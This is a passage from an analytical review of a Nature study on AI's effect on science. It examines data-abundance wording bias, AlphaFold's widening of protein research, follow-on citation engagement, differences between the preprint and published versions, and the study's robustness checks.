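A more serious problem is that the abstracts of AI papers often mention the dataset used to train or test a model. The word "dataset" will therefore appear more often in topics with many AI papers, even if those topics have no more data than others. Hao and colleagues measured prior impact using only the non-AI papers on each topic, but they do not describe doing the same for data abundance.

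A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose data-related words appear in 80% of AI abstracts and an average of 20% of other abstracts, and that the 20% figure varies between topics with a standard deviation of five percentage points. Even if AI use were unrelated to the amount of data available, topics with a larger share of AI papers would still tend to have more abstracts containing data-related words. This correlation would grow as topics differed more in their use of AI.

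| Standard deviation of AI use across topics | False correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points | 0.06 |
| 2 percentage points | 0.23 |
| 3 percentage points | 0.34 |
| 4 percentage points | 0.43 |

AI was rare in the machine learning era, so its use probably varied little between most topics. Wording therefore may not account for much of the 0.24. Wording could more easily account for the later rise, because differences in AI use between topics could grow as AI spread. The team could check this by recounting the words in non-AI papers only.

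### The feedback loop

Hao and colleagues suspect that data and attention reinforce each other. They propose, Zhao reports, that a popular problem leads scientists to build a large dataset, which makes AI useful, and that the resulting advances draw more scientists to the same problem. "We're like pack animals," Evans told her. The University of Chicago adds that AI users move to areas with benchmarks, standard tests on which researchers can show measurable progress.

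Xu's example is AlphaFold, and its history fits the proposal well. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein recount it in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*. A protein's shape helps determine what it does and which drugs might bind to it. Since the 1970s, biologists have deposited about 130,000 unique protein structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. One structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, which would put the value of the collection at around $13 billion.

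The field also had a benchmark, a contest held every two years from 1994 in which teams predicted structures that other scientists had found by experiment but not yet released. Winning teams' average scores rarely exceeded 40 out of 100 until 2016. AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 in 2020, which the organisers had long considered as good as an experiment. The main paper on AlphaFold 2 now has more than 47,000 citations. Xu told Zhao that after a success like this, "all you're thinking is how you can build on AlphaFold" before anyone else does, which leaves other fields unexplored.

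Hao and colleagues compare this clustering to searching "under the lamp post", where the light is good, instead of where the lost object might be. They worry most about questions on the origins of natural phenomena, for which data are necessarily scarce. They also describe "collective hill-climbing", in which researchers all climb the same popular mountain by the same route instead of looking for a higher one.

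The correlation with data supports only one part of the loop, the link between datasets and AI use, and it cannot show which came first. Scientists may also build datasets because they want to use AI. The near-zero correlation with prior impact is some evidence against the idea that the loop begins with popular problems, though citations per paper are a poor measure of popularity. A better test would be to follow topics over time and check whether AI papers increased after a large dataset was released, and whether scientists from other topics then moved in.

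### The dispute over online journals

Evans had made a similar argument about online journals in *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (2008), his study of citations to 34 million articles. He attributed the narrower range of citations to researchers searching online and following links, which takes them more directly to what others already consider important. They are less likely to come across articles on other subjects, as they would when leafing through a printed journal.

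The Scholarly Kitchen's *Online Journal Paradox* (2008), a post on a blog about academic publishing, attributed the narrowing of researchers' reading to the tools that came with online access. Search engines ranked articles by relevance or citations and linked to related work, which encouraged researchers to converge on the same articles. On this view, articles could be online without narrowing what researchers read if the search tools were different.

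Another objection was that citations may not reflect how many articles researchers look at. Open Access News (2008) compared Evans's result with a study by Eger, which found that access to more literature greatly increased the number of articles researchers requested. The two findings could both be true if researchers looked at more articles but cited fewer of them.

The most direct challenge came from three Montreal researchers, Larivière, Gingras and Archambault. *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007* (2008) analysed citations to more than 27 million papers and found that citations were becoming less concentrated. In medicine, 80% of citations in the first two years after publication went to the most-cited 24% of papers from 1990, but to the most-cited 33% of papers from 2005. In the natural sciences and engineering, the corresponding share of papers rose from 23% to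 28%. The share of papers that went uncited also fell. The researchers published their objections as a letter in *Science* in January 2009.

Larivière and colleagues also used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the measure of concentration that Evans had used. Economists calculate it by squaring each company's share of a market and adding up the results. For citations, each paper's share takes the place of a company's:

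HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is 0.01 if 100 papers receive equal numbers of citations, and 0.001 if 1,000 papers do. It therefore tends to fall as the literature grows, and part of the decline that Larivière and colleagues found reflects that growth.

The two studies also addressed different questions. Evans estimated how citations changed with online availability, while Larivière and colleagues measured the overall trend without including online availability. Online journals could have narrowed citation while other changes widened it by more. Larivière and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule this out, but argued that any such effect must be marginal or an artefact, because citations were still becoming more dispersed even though most journals were online. The Scholarly Kitchen (2008) called their simple descriptive approach very convincing but did not dismiss Evans's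 work.

The same distinction applies to AI, which can pull its users towards familiar subjects while the whole literature becomes more varied.

### AlphaFold and neglected proteins

AlphaFold may also provide the best evidence against the idea that AI keeps scientists on topics with plentiful data. Hill and Stein used its release to test whether new predictions drew biologists to less-studied proteins.

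In July 2021, Google DeepMind released predicted structures for about 365,000 proteins. It added another 560,000 that December and expanded the database to more than 200 million in July 2022. The predictions added little for proteins whose structures biologists had already found by experiment, but for the others they supplied information that might otherwise have taken years to get. Hill and Stein could therefore use the "solved" proteins as a comparison group for the "unsolved" ones.

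Hill and Stein followed 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024 in SwissProt, a database whose biologists read papers and link each one to the proteins it is about. Only about 8% of SwissProt proteins had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. Hill and Stein left out papers that reported structures because they wanted to study how scientists used structural information, not how often scientists produced it.

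Solved proteins already had between 9 and 18 times as many papers on average, depending on how one counts papers that cover several proteins. Comparing the number of papers added to each group would therefore have been misleading, so the economists compared growth rates:

Relative increase = (unsolved after ÷ unsolved before) ÷ (solved after ÷ solved before) − 1

If papers on unsolved proteins rose from 1,000 to 1,220 a year while papers on solved proteins stayed at 5,000, the relative increase would be 22%. Comparing the growth of two groups in this way, a method called difference-in-differences, removes any change that affects both equally, such as a general rise in publishing. The method assumes the two groups would have grown at the same rate without AlphaFold. They grew at similar rates before 2021, which makes the assumption more believable.

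After the release, research on unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to research on solved ones, and by 35% to 40% in 2024. The abstract gives the range as 15% to 40%. The increase covered research on what proteins do, how cells make them and how they contribute to disease.

In one case, Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that Bouncer, a protein on the surface of zebrafish eggs, was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction. This helped the team propose that Tmem81 joins two other sperm proteins to form a complex that recognises Bouncer. The team then confirmed this by experiment.

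Something else around 2021 could have drawn attention to unsolved proteins, so Hill and Stein checked citations to the three main AlphaFold papers. By 2024, papers on unsolved proteins cited them about 50% more often than papers on solved proteins did, as expected if AlphaFold caused the shift. But only about 2% of all the protein papers cited any of the three, so either many scientists used the predictions without citing them or AlphaFold cannot account for the whole increase.

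The result held but was smaller when the economists counted a protein as solved if biologists knew the structure of a similar one. With the broadest definition, the relative increase was 7% to 17%.

Because the figures are relative, they could reflect more work on unsolved proteins, less on solved ones, or both. Either change would shift attention towards neglected proteins, but the imbalance is still large. If solved proteins had ten times as many papers each before AlphaFold, a 40% relative increase for unsolved proteins would reduce that to about seven times.

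Hill and Stein found no clear shift towards unsolved proteins in early drug research. They used a public database of tests that check whether small molecules bind to a protein, an early step in the search for a drug. Their estimate is imprecise and could have missed a modest shift, because only 1% of the proteins had any recorded tests and companies keep many of their results private.

The economists Hill and Stein think that knowing a protein's structure is probably not enough to start a search for drugs. Before a company tests thousands of molecules on a protein, it needs evidence that the protein matters in a disease, which takes experiments on cells and animals. The growth in basic research may eventually supply this evidence. A shortage of promising proteins is an unlikely reason, because drugs might act on as many as 4,500 proteins and approved drugs target only about 15% of them, according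 to a US government programme that Hill and Stein cite.

### When a tool widens research

*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, a preprint by Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), reaches a similar conclusion by tracking which proteins structural biologists choose for their experiments. The researchers counted a structure as novel if nobody had solved a closely related protein by the year before. The share of novel structures had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but it levelled off after AlphaFold 2. By late 2024, it was 4.4 percentage points higher than if the earlier trend had continued.

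The change occurred mainly among proteins for which AlphaFold's predictions were reliable, and among papers that cited AlphaFold. That makes an unrelated cause less likely, but Sun and colleagues cannot rule out the effects of laboratories reopening after the pandemic or of other new AI tools for proteins. Their estimate also assumes that the earlier decline would have continued in a straight line.

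The shift also reached other biomedical research. By 2025, among papers that used structural information, the share studying genes without an experimental structure was 5.6 percentage points above its earlier trend. Papers on human genes that scientists had neglected relative to their likely importance also became more common than expected from the earlier trend.

Sun and colleagues explain the difference between AlphaFold and tools that narrow research by asking where a tool helps most. They define its information gain for a project as:

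r(z) = chance of success with the tool ÷ chance of success without it

Sun and colleagues call an AI tool "data-reinforcing" if it helps less as projects move further from existing knowledge, and "frontier-expanding" if it helps more.

This invented example shows how two useful tools can push a scientist in opposite directions. She can study a familiar protein or an unfamiliar one, and a discovery about the unfamiliar one would be worth five times as much. Before costs, the expected value of each choice is the chance of success multiplied by the value of the discovery.

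| | Familiar protein: chance of success | Expected value | Unfamiliar protein: chance of success | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 60% | 0.60 | 10% | 0.50 |
| Data-reinforcing tool | 90% | 0.90 | 12% | 0.60 |
| Frontier-expanding tool | 66% | 0.66 | 30% | 1.50 |

Without a tool, she slightly prefers the familiar protein. The data-reinforcing tool improves her chances with both proteins but makes the familiar one much more attractive. The frontier-expanding tool leads her to switch to the other protein.

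Molecular replacement illustrates both cases. Biologists use it to work out a protein's structure from X-ray measurements, starting from the known structure of a similar protein, so it favoured proteins with well-studied relatives. AlphaFold's predictions can also serve as starting structures, and Hill and Stein found that biologists adopted them mainly where no similar experimental structure existed. Among the proteins least similar to any with a known structure, the share of X-ray structures found by molecular replacement rose by 21 percentage points.

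AlphaFold could help with unfamiliar proteins because it had learned patterns that hold well beyond the proteins whose structures were already solved. It also draws on the sequences of related proteins, which are cheap to obtain and number in the hundreds of millions. Its average confidence was nearly the same for solved and unsolved proteins. A model that works only on cases much like its training data would not help in the same way, even if it scored well on a benchmark.

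In economic models by Joshua Gans, summarised in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, the effect depends more on how capable the AI is. In these models, AI fills gaps between things scientists already know. Weak or moderate AI makes incremental work easier, so scientists do more of it, and only highly capable AI leads them towards novel research. But greater capability does not guarantee variety in practice. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, found that ideas from AI systems built on large language models were more concentrated than human papers in the same research area.

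AlphaFold is one tool in one field, and the studies of it do not refute Hao and colleagues' results. Biologists may have spread out across more proteins while AlphaFold drew scientists and money into protein research from elsewhere. Hill and Stein compared proteins with one another, so they could not have detected that kind of narrowing.

Hao and colleagues' classifier may have missed much of the widening, because it probably overlooks papers that mention AlphaFold only in the methods section. If such a paper is about a previously unstudied protein, the classifier would count it as non-AI research and make that group look more varied, even though AI helped make the research possible.

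## Are papers that build on AI work less connected to one another?

Hao and colleagues also studied the later papers that cite AI papers. They measured how often papers that cite the same original also cite one another, which they called follow-on engagement. It was 22% lower among papers that cite AI papers than among those that cite other papers.

### Counting the links

When *n* papers cite the same original, they form n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs. In each pair, the later paper could cite the earlier one, so this is also the largest possible number of links. If *k* of the links exist, then:

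Follow-on engagement = 2k ÷ (n(n − 1))

Suppose five papers cite a study of a fish hormone. Ten links are possible among the five, so if two exist, engagement is 20%.

If we drew each citation as a line, engagement of 0% would look like a star, with five papers linked to the original but not to each other. Engagement of 100% would look like a web, because every paper would also cite all the earlier ones. Hao and colleagues write that AI research tends towards the star, while dense webs are characteristic of emerging fields, where researchers respond to each other's work as well as to the original paper.

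The comparison covers 23.3 million original papers, and engagement was lower around AI papers in all six disciplines. The 22% difference is relative, so if engagement around other papers were 10%, it would be 7.8% around AI papers. Papers that cite the same original rarely cite each other, whether or not the original is an AI paper. In a sample of pairs that the team drew for a separate analysis, fewer than 9% did, so the absolute difference between the two groups is small.

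The formula also defines engagement generously, since it counts a passing mention the same as a detailed critique. *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?* (2026) rates how deeply articles engage with the works they cite, on a scale from 1 to 5. Of about 35,000 pairs of an article and a cited work, 64.1% were at the lowest level and just over 2% were at the top two levels.

### Ambiguity and engagement

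The measure builds on *Ambiguity and Engagement*, which Evans published with the sociologist Peter McMahan in the *American Journal of Sociology* in 2018. They studied whether vague language helps or hinders a scholarly community. On his research page, McMahan argues that imprecision can hold a community together and lead to more fruitful work. This may be because people with different interests can gather around a term that each understands differently. In *Explaining ambiguity in scientific language*, Sterner (2022) gives the example of "biodiversity", which can mean the number of species, genetic variety or all living things. He argues that such ambiguity can also do harm.

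Chan (2021) describes McMahan and Evans's method in *increased word ambiguity in abstracts was associated with slightly lower modularity*, a set of reading notes on their article. McMahan and Evans analysed about 1.1 million abstracts. They used thesauruses to list each word's possible meanings, estimated how likely each meaning was in context, and checked the results against human judgments. They then built a citation network around each article and calculated the network's modularity, which is high when a network splits neatly into separate clusters. Articles with more ambiguous abstracts had slightly less modular networks.

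The *Nature* study adopted the idea of engagement but did not use modularity to measure it. Its measure, follow-on engagement, depends only on the number of links between citing papers, whereas modularity depends on how those links are arranged. Two groups of citing papers with equal numbers of links can therefore have the same follow-on engagement even if one group is connected throughout and the other is split into two clusters with no links between them.

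The earlier research also suggests a harmless reason for low engagement. A paper reporting that a neural network identified 95% of tumours may be less ambiguous, and so leave readers less to argue about, than a paper proposing a new concept of disease. But ambiguity probably can't explain much of the 22% gap because, according to Chan, its effect was about a tenth that of the number of disciplines involved.

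### Popular papers tend to score lower

The number of possible links between citing papers grows roughly with the square of the number of papers, but each paper can include only a limited number of references. If 21 papers cite an original and each cites an average of two of the others, they have 42 of 210 possible links, and engagement is 20%. With 201 citing papers, each would have to cite an average of 20 of the others to reach the same percentage.

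AI papers receive about twice as many citations a year as other papers, and this alone may explain their lower engagement. When the number of citing papers doubles, engagement stays roughly the same only if each of them cites twice as many of the others. If each cites only 56% more, engagement falls by 22%, which is the entire reported gap.

Popularity could contribute less, because a few very successful papers probably account for much of that citation advantage. Comparing AI papers with other papers that have the same number of citations would test this. Hao and colleagues made this comparison when they measured the ground covered by paper families, but they don't describe doing so for engagement.

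Timing could matter as well. AI papers collect citations faster than other papers in their first years, so more of the papers citing them may appear at nearly the same time. Two papers published in the same month can rarely cite each other, but the formula counts a link between them as possible. If three of the five papers on the fish hormone came out together, only seven of the ten possible links would be realistic, and the two actual links would be 29% of the total instead of 20%.

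### A few papers receive most of the citations

Hao and colleagues see further evidence of a star-like structure in how citations are distributed. Among AI papers, the most-cited 22.20% receive 80% of all citations, and the top 54.14% receive 95%. The team measured the inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every paper has the same number of citations and 1 if a single paper has them all. The coefficient was 0.754 for AI papers and 0.690 for other papers.

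Zhao reports that AI papers "orbit a small number of superstar papers", but gives no comparable figure for other research alongside the 80% figure. Citations are very unequal throughout science. In the study by Larivière and colleagues, 28% of natural science and engineering papers published in 2005 received 80% of the citations from the first two years. This comparison is rough because the periods differ, but it suggests that the AI figure is not far from normal. The difference between the two Gini coefficients is better evidence that AI citations are more concentrated.

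Part of that difference could come from the ages of the papers. Suppose half the papers in a group are new and have one citation each, and the other half are older and have ten each. The group's Gini coefficient is 0.41, even though papers of the same age have the same number of citations. AI research has grown so fast that its mix of old and new papers differs from that of other research. The team found the same pattern among papers published since 2023, so age is less likely to explain the whole gap, but they don't report separate coefficients for those papers in the text.

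Citations can be unequal without forming a star, a pattern in which papers cite the same study but not one another. The thousands of papers that cite a famous study may also cite one another heavily, while those that cite an obscure one may not cite one another at all.

### The "lonely crowds"

To find out what low engagement might lead to, Hao and colleagues sampled 590,325,130 pairs of papers in which both papers cite the same original. In 51,723,984 of the pairs, one paper also cites the other. They call these pairs engaged and the rest disengaged. For each pair, they measured how far apart the two papers are in the embedding space.

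| | Engaged pairs | Disengaged pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 51.7 million | 538.6 million |
| Median distance, engaged pairs = 100 | 100 | 118 |
| Smallest distance, engaged pairs = 100 | 100 | 23 |

Disengaged papers are typically 18.11% farther apart than engaged ones, as expected for papers on less closely related subjects. But the closest disengaged papers are 76.51% closer together than the closest engaged ones. Hao and colleagues infer that researchers who do not engage with each other sometimes do nearly the same work without knowing it. They describe AI research as forming "lonely crowds" around popular topics, where many people work on the same thing but interact little.

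The smallest distance is weak evidence for this. There are over ten times as many disengaged pairs as engaged ones, so they are more likely to include a very small distance by chance. If distances were spread evenly from zero upwards in both groups, the closest disengaged pair would on average be about 90% closer than the closest engaged pair. Very small distances are probably rarer in the real data than under an even spread, which would reduce the effect of group size. The team could remove this effect by repeatedly drawing 51.7 million disengaged pairs and comparing those with the engaged ones.

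Even then, the result would rest on a handful of pairs out of hundreds of millions, and some of those pairs may not be independent work. A conference paper and its later journal version can have almost identical abstracts and reference lists. If the second does not cite the first, the two will look like an extreme case of researchers unknowingly repeating each other. Comparing the closest 1% of each group would be more reliable. The team's chart marks that point, but the text does not give the figure.

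A larger gap in the argument is that Hao and colleagues report distances by whether the paired papers cite each other, but not by whether the original paper they both cite used AI. To conclude that AI leads to more duplicated work, we would need evidence that close pairs that don't cite each other are more common around AI papers than around others. Lower engagement doesn't establish this, because most pairs that don't cite each other are farther apart than pairs that do, so having more of them could just as well mean more variety.

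### Families of AI papers reach farther

The team's analysis of paper families supports that more favourable possibility. A family consists of an original paper and the later papers that cite it. Hao and colleagues measured how far the family extends as citations accumulate:

Family extent = the largest distance from the original to any paper that cites it

Families of AI papers extended 3.46% farther on average. The researchers compared families at 32 points, and AI families extended farther at 30 of them by a loose statistical standard (P of 0.1 or less). They conclude that the narrowness of AI research does not come from each AI paper leading to a narrow range of further work.

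This percentage is compatible with the 4.63% deficit in knowledge extent because the team measured the two from different points. Knowledge extent starts from the centre of a group of papers, and family extent starts from the original paper. If the original is at 0 on a line and every paper that cites it is at 10, the family extent is 10, although the citing papers are all on the same topic. If they are spread between −5 and 5, the family extent is only 5, although they cover a much wider range of topics. A large family extent therefore means that at least one later paper is on a subject far from the original, not necessarily that the later papers differ from one another.

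The two results also describe different sets of papers. The 4.63% comes from comparing AI papers with other papers, while a family consists mostly of papers that cite the original, whether or not they use AI. Most citations to AI papers come from non-AI papers, so many of the scientists in the "lonely crowds" probably wrote non-AI papers. AI papers could be concentrated on a few subjects while the papers that cite them range widely.

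### A method with users in many fields

If many AI papers supply methods that scientists in different fields use, we would expect both low engagement and long reach. A malaria researcher and a plant biologist may both cite the main AlphaFold paper because they needed to know a protein's shape, but have little reason to cite each other. But most papers that cite a study of one malaria protein are about malaria, and their authors are likely to know one another's work.

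Other evidence fits this explanation. Gao and Wang found that AI papers receive a larger share of their citations from outside their own discipline than other papers do. *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?* reports that authors tend to engage more deeply with work from their own discipline. A paper with readers in many disciplines may therefore prompt less discussion among them. The typical distances in the pair analysis also fit the explanation, since papers that do not cite each other are usually on less similar subjects.

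Hao and colleagues found lower engagement in every discipline, but this does not rule out the explanation, because they grouped the results by the discipline of the original paper. The papers that cite a medical AI paper may come from any field.

The whole gap could arise without anyone ignoring relevant work. Suppose 20% of close pairs and 5% of distant pairs cite each other, whether or not the original paper used AI. If the only difference is that the papers citing AI work are more varied, a smaller share of their pairs will be close, so a smaller share will cite each other.

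| For every 1,000 pairs | Close pairs (linked) | Distant pairs (linked) | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original without AI | 400 (80) | 600 (30) | 11.0% |
| Original with AI | 240 (48) | 760 (38) | 8.6% |

Engagement is 22% lower around the AI papers, yet researchers on similar subjects cite each other just as often in both groups.

Hao and colleagues could test this with their existing data by dividing the 590 million pairs according to whether the original used AI, then comparing pairs that are equally far apart in subject and cite originals with similar numbers of citations. If the gap disappeared, the variety of the citing papers would explain it. If papers on nearly the same subject still cited each other less when they shared an AI reference, "lonely crowds" would be a much better description.

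As with knowledge extent, it would help to compare AI with other methods. If engagement is just as low among papers that build on a new statistical test or a way of staining cells, the cause is probably that the work they cite is about methods, not that it involves AI. Researchers could also read a few hundred of the closest pairs that don't cite each other to see how many really repeat each other's work. Even scientists in distant fields can lose something by not citing one another. The malaria researcher, for example, may already have corrected an error in AlphaFold's predictions that the plant biologist is about to run into.

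## How much do the results change with the data and the method?

Hao and colleagues had to decide which papers to include, which of those used AI and which scientists to compare. Marginal Revolution's *Claims about AI and science* (2026), a short post on an economics blog, advises readers to take the study's figures as "quite context-specific numbers" rather than absolutes. The study's history supports that advice, because the team published the same comparisons twice, using different data, and some of the results changed a great deal.

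### The preprint and the published paper

| | First preprint, December 2024 | *Nature*, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers analysed | 67.9 million | 41.3 million |
| AI-augmented papers | 1,068,694 (1.57%) | 310,957 (0.75%) |
| Papers a year, adopters ÷ non-adopters | 1.67 | 3.02 |
| Citations a year, adopters ÷ non-adopters | 3.16 | 4.84 |
| Head start in leading research | About 4 years | 1.37 years |
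| Knowledge extent of AI papers compared with others | −4.96% | −4.63% |
| Follow-on engagement around AI papers compared with others | −24.40% | −22.00% |

All five differences kept their direction. The two that concern science as a whole, knowledge extent and follow-on engagement, each shrank by less than a tenth.

The career results changed much more between the two versions, and in different directions. In the preprint, adopters published 67.37% more papers than non-adopters. In the *Nature* version, the difference was 202%, three times as large. But the time by which adopters became research leaders earlier than non-adopters fell by about two-thirds.

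The published comparison of output covers more than five million scientists, so random error is too small to explain changes this large. The changes must come from the team's choices about data and definitions. The study's P values and confidence intervals do not reflect the uncertainty from those choices, so a result with a P value below 0.001 can still double when the researchers select papers differently.

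### What changed during review

The published analysis uses the March 2025 version of OpenAlex, from two months after *Nature* received the manuscript, and includes papers from 2025. The team must therefore have rebuilt at least part of its dataset during peer review. The supplement also contains several analyses that answer objections a reviewer might raise, such as the comparison with nanotechnology and the removal of review articles, and the team probably added some of them for that reason.

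The collection shrank by 39%, but the number of AI papers in it fell by 71%. If the team had only removed papers and had not changed the classifier, the 26.6 million removed papers would have included about 758,000 AI papers (2.8%), nearly four times the share among the papers it kept. Either the team removed papers that were unusually likely to use AI, or it ended up with a stricter classifier, or both. Removing such papers would change which parts of science the study covers, and a stricter classifier would change what counts as AI. Hao and colleagues give their final selection rules in the published paper but do not explain how those rules altered the results.

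The University of Chicago has given the final citation ratio as 4.85 instead of 4.84, perhaps because of rounding or a late revision.

### Why the career figures moved

Adopters received roughly 89% more citations per paper than non-adopters in the preprint, and 60% more in *Nature*. Their lead in total citations therefore grew from the preprint to *Nature* only because their lead in output grew.

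The fall in the number of AI papers also changes who counts as an adopter, but if the labels were random, it would probably have made the output gap smaller rather than larger. In the earlier example of scientists with five or 50 papers, raising the share of randomly labelled papers from 0.75% to 1.57% increases the false output ratio from 1.9 to 2.2. This happens because more of the prolific scientists are counted as adopters, which lowers the average output of the remaining non-adopters.

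Something else must have raised the ratio. The team may have compared a different set of scientists, or the final classifier may have picked out papers by more productive people. The choice of scientists does affect the ratio, since leaving out occasional authors lowers the published figure to 2.40.

It is hard to tell exactly which scientists the published comparison includes. The chart captions give the number of researchers as 5,377,346. In the supplement, however, Hao and colleagues write that they found the advantages in output and citations among 2.3 million scientists with complete careers, the sample they used to study promotion.

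The check on scientists who published without a break implies a third total for the number of researchers in the dataset. The team describes the 1,495,265 people with at least five consecutive years of publishing as 52.30% of all researchers in the dataset, and the 525,716 with at least ten as 18.39%. Both percentages work out to a total of about 2.86 million, which matches the 2,858,901 people the team counted as having finished their careers when it used a two-year threshold for leaving research. If the two groups came from that sample, the check left out everyone who was still publishing.

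The reason for the smaller head start is also unclear. The sample includes only people who have stopped publishing, so a change in the mix of starting dates could have reduced the head start by itself.

### Why the collective figures stayed put

Knowledge extent is less sensitive to the number of papers, because the team always compares samples of 1,000. It also doesn't depend on who counts as an adopter.

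But the measure varies little in general. In the published charts, the extents for all six disciplines lie between about 11 and 14, even though medicine and geology study very different things. The measure is therefore unlikely to change much when researchers revise the set of papers within each discipline.

A result can hold across datasets and still be wrong if the same bias affects all of them. If AI papers look similar because they share technical vocabulary, they will look similar in a collection of 68 million papers as well as in one of 41 million. Citations could likewise explain the lower engagement in both versions, because AI papers were cited more in both and widely cited papers tend to have lower engagement.

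### The robustness checks

Hao and colleagues repeated parts of their analysis with other data and settings. They report consistent results, but no single check covers all five headline results.

| Check | Output | Citations | Leadership | Knowledge extent | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only papers also in Web of Science | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only scientists with unbroken publication records | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
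| Two or four years without papers counts as leaving | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Cosine instead of straight-line distance | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Embeddings reduced to 135 dimensions | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The team also repeated some of the analysis using only papers from the generative AI era, but those charts don't cover output either. The output ratio, which rose so much between versions, therefore had fewer checks than the citation ratio. It fell by a fifth in the one check listed here.

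The team matched 23,576,370 of its papers, or 57% of the total, to records in Web of Science, a more selective database than OpenAlex, using DOIs (permanent identifiers for publications) or PubMed numbers. Restricting the analysis to these papers tests whether the results depend on obscure journals or poor records that OpenAlex includes and Web of Science does not.

Restricting the data to Web of Science journals also tests the career measure in a limited way. A scientist whose first paper as last author appeared in a journal outside Web of Science becomes a leader later in the restricted data, or never. The finding that AI adopters become leaders sooner held despite these changes.

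However, the team used Web of Science only to select papers from the existing dataset. If OpenAlex had merged two people into a single author, they stayed merged, and any paper wrongly flagged as using AI stayed flagged. Some agreement between the results is also to be expected, because the selected papers make up more than half of the full dataset. Comparing them with the 17.7 million papers that did not match would be more informative, because the two groups have no papers in common.

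**Distance formulas.** The main analysis uses straight-line, or Euclidean, distance. The alternative, cosine distance, depends only on the angle θ between the directions of the two points as seen from the origin of the space:

Cosine distance = 1 − cos θ

These two measures are closely related. If both papers' embeddings have a length of 1, then:

Euclidean distance² = 2 × cosine distance

The two distance formulas can rank pairs of papers differently, from closest to farthest, only to the extent that the papers' embeddings differ in length. Hao and colleagues note that the two distances are highly correlated, so a change in the direction of the result would have been surprising.

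The size of a gap depends on the distance formula, which is another reason to treat the 4.63% figure as specific to one way of measuring. With embeddings of length 1, a pair that is 5% closer in straight-line distance is almost 10% closer in cosine distance. The supplement shows the cosine results in charts but gives no percentage to compare with the 4.63%.

Distances in 768 dimensions can be hard to interpret because many small differences add up. The team used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the papers vary most. They kept the first 135, which accounted for 90% of the variation, and measured breadth again. AI papers still had lower extent and entropy.

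This is a stricter test than changing the formula. Discarding 10% of the variation removes, on average, 10% of the squared distance between papers. The 4.63% gap is about 9% in squared distance, so the discarded part was roughly as large as the gap. If the gap had existed only in the discarded directions, it would have disappeared.

Hao and colleagues also tried 86 and 197 dimensions, which preserve 80% and 95% of the variation. They compared distances between sampled pairs of papers but did not recalculate knowledge extent. The new distances correlated with the original ones at more than 0.95.

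Every version of the space still comes from SPECTER 2.0. The team's robustness checks don't include a different embedding model or positions based only on citations, either of which would better test whether SPECTER 2.0 makes AI papers look too similar.

AI adopters still became leaders sooner and more often when the team changed the threshold for counting someone as having left research from three years to two or four. This makes it less likely that the result depends on misclassifying people who had only paused, since 44.67% of pauses in the data lasted just one year.

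But the three samples consist largely of the same people. Anyone who has published nothing for four years has also published nothing for three or two, so the 1,947,315 careers in the smallest sample should all be in the other two. They make up 85% of the main sample. With so few people differing between samples, only very fragile results would reverse.

### Choices the checks leave alone

All these checks use the same set of papers flagged by the classifier and count a scientist as an adopter after one AI paper. Yet the number of flagged papers is among the largest differences between the two versions of the study. The matched comparison, which reduces the output advantage to about 10%, deals with selection more directly, but it also uses the same flagged papers and definition of an adopter.

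The classifier gives each paper a probability, so the team could move the cut-off without collecting new data. It could also require two or three AI papers before counting someone as an adopter, as Gao and Wang did. Three cut-offs, three definitions of an adopter and three groups of scientists would give 27 estimates of the output ratio. The published 3.02 would be much more convincing if these estimates ranged from 2.8 to 3.2, but if they ranged from 1.5 to 4, no single number should be in a headline.

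### Has anyone repeated the study?

Most of the study's materials are free to download, including OpenAlex, BERT and SPECTER 2.0, but Web of Science requires a subscription. An outside group could rebuild the classifier from the paper's description, but the new version would not flag exactly the same papers, because the team chose its negative examples at random. OpenAlex also changes continually, so an exact repeat would need the data from March 2025. With the original list of flagged papers, the group could test the later steps separately from the classifier.

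No independent team appears to have published a repeat of the whole analysis, and *Nature* does not appear to have published a formal comment on it.

Other studies support some of the results. Gao and Wang found a citation advantage for AI papers using a different method of detecting them, and *When AI Meets Science* also found AI research concentrated in relatively few topics. However, *When AI Meets Science* uses OpenAlex, as the Nature study does, and Gao and Wang used the Microsoft database from which OpenAlex grew, so errors in the older records could affect all three studies. Neither of the other studies tests the 1.37-year head start or the 22% gap in engagement, which only one team has calculated.

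## Do the findings apply to ChatGPT and later AI systems?

The newest papers in the *Nature* study date from early 2025, and even among these, image-recognition networks and support vector machines are more common than language models. The main figures therefore mostly describe AI that analyses data. Hao and colleagues checked whether some of their results hold for recent papers, but most of the evidence on chatbots comes from other research.

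### Papers published since 2023

About 12% of the study's papers (4,797,614) come from the generative AI era. The team repeated its analyses of citations, breadth and engagement on these papers alone, and all the differences were in the same direction as in the original analyses.

| Part of the analysis | All years | Since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the dataset | 41,298,433 | 4,797,614 |
| Papers in the citation comparison | 27,405,011 | 1,888,694 |
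| Researchers in the citation comparison | 5,377,346 | 2,888,737 |
| Original papers in the engagement comparison | 23,342,516 | 518,156 |
| Pairs of papers citing the same original | 590,325,130 | 258,529 |

The samples shrink most in analyses that depend on later papers. Engagement can't be calculated until at least two papers cite the original, and a paper from mid-2024 had less than a year to collect citations before the data ended. The short window also makes AI research look better than it would over a longer period, because AI papers gain citations faster than others at first, but the rate also falls faster later.

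Hao and colleagues could not repeat the career analysis because too little time had passed for junior scientists to become leaders. The main career sample also leaves out everyone who published after 2022, so the 1.37-year head start was calculated without anyone who published in the ChatGPT era.

Even the recent subset includes every kind of AI paper published since 2023, so it is not a test of generative AI. The effects could run in the same direction only because recent papers using older methods resemble earlier papers that used them. The team has already extracted method names from abstracts, so it could compare papers that name a language model with other AI papers from the same years.

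### A different kind of use

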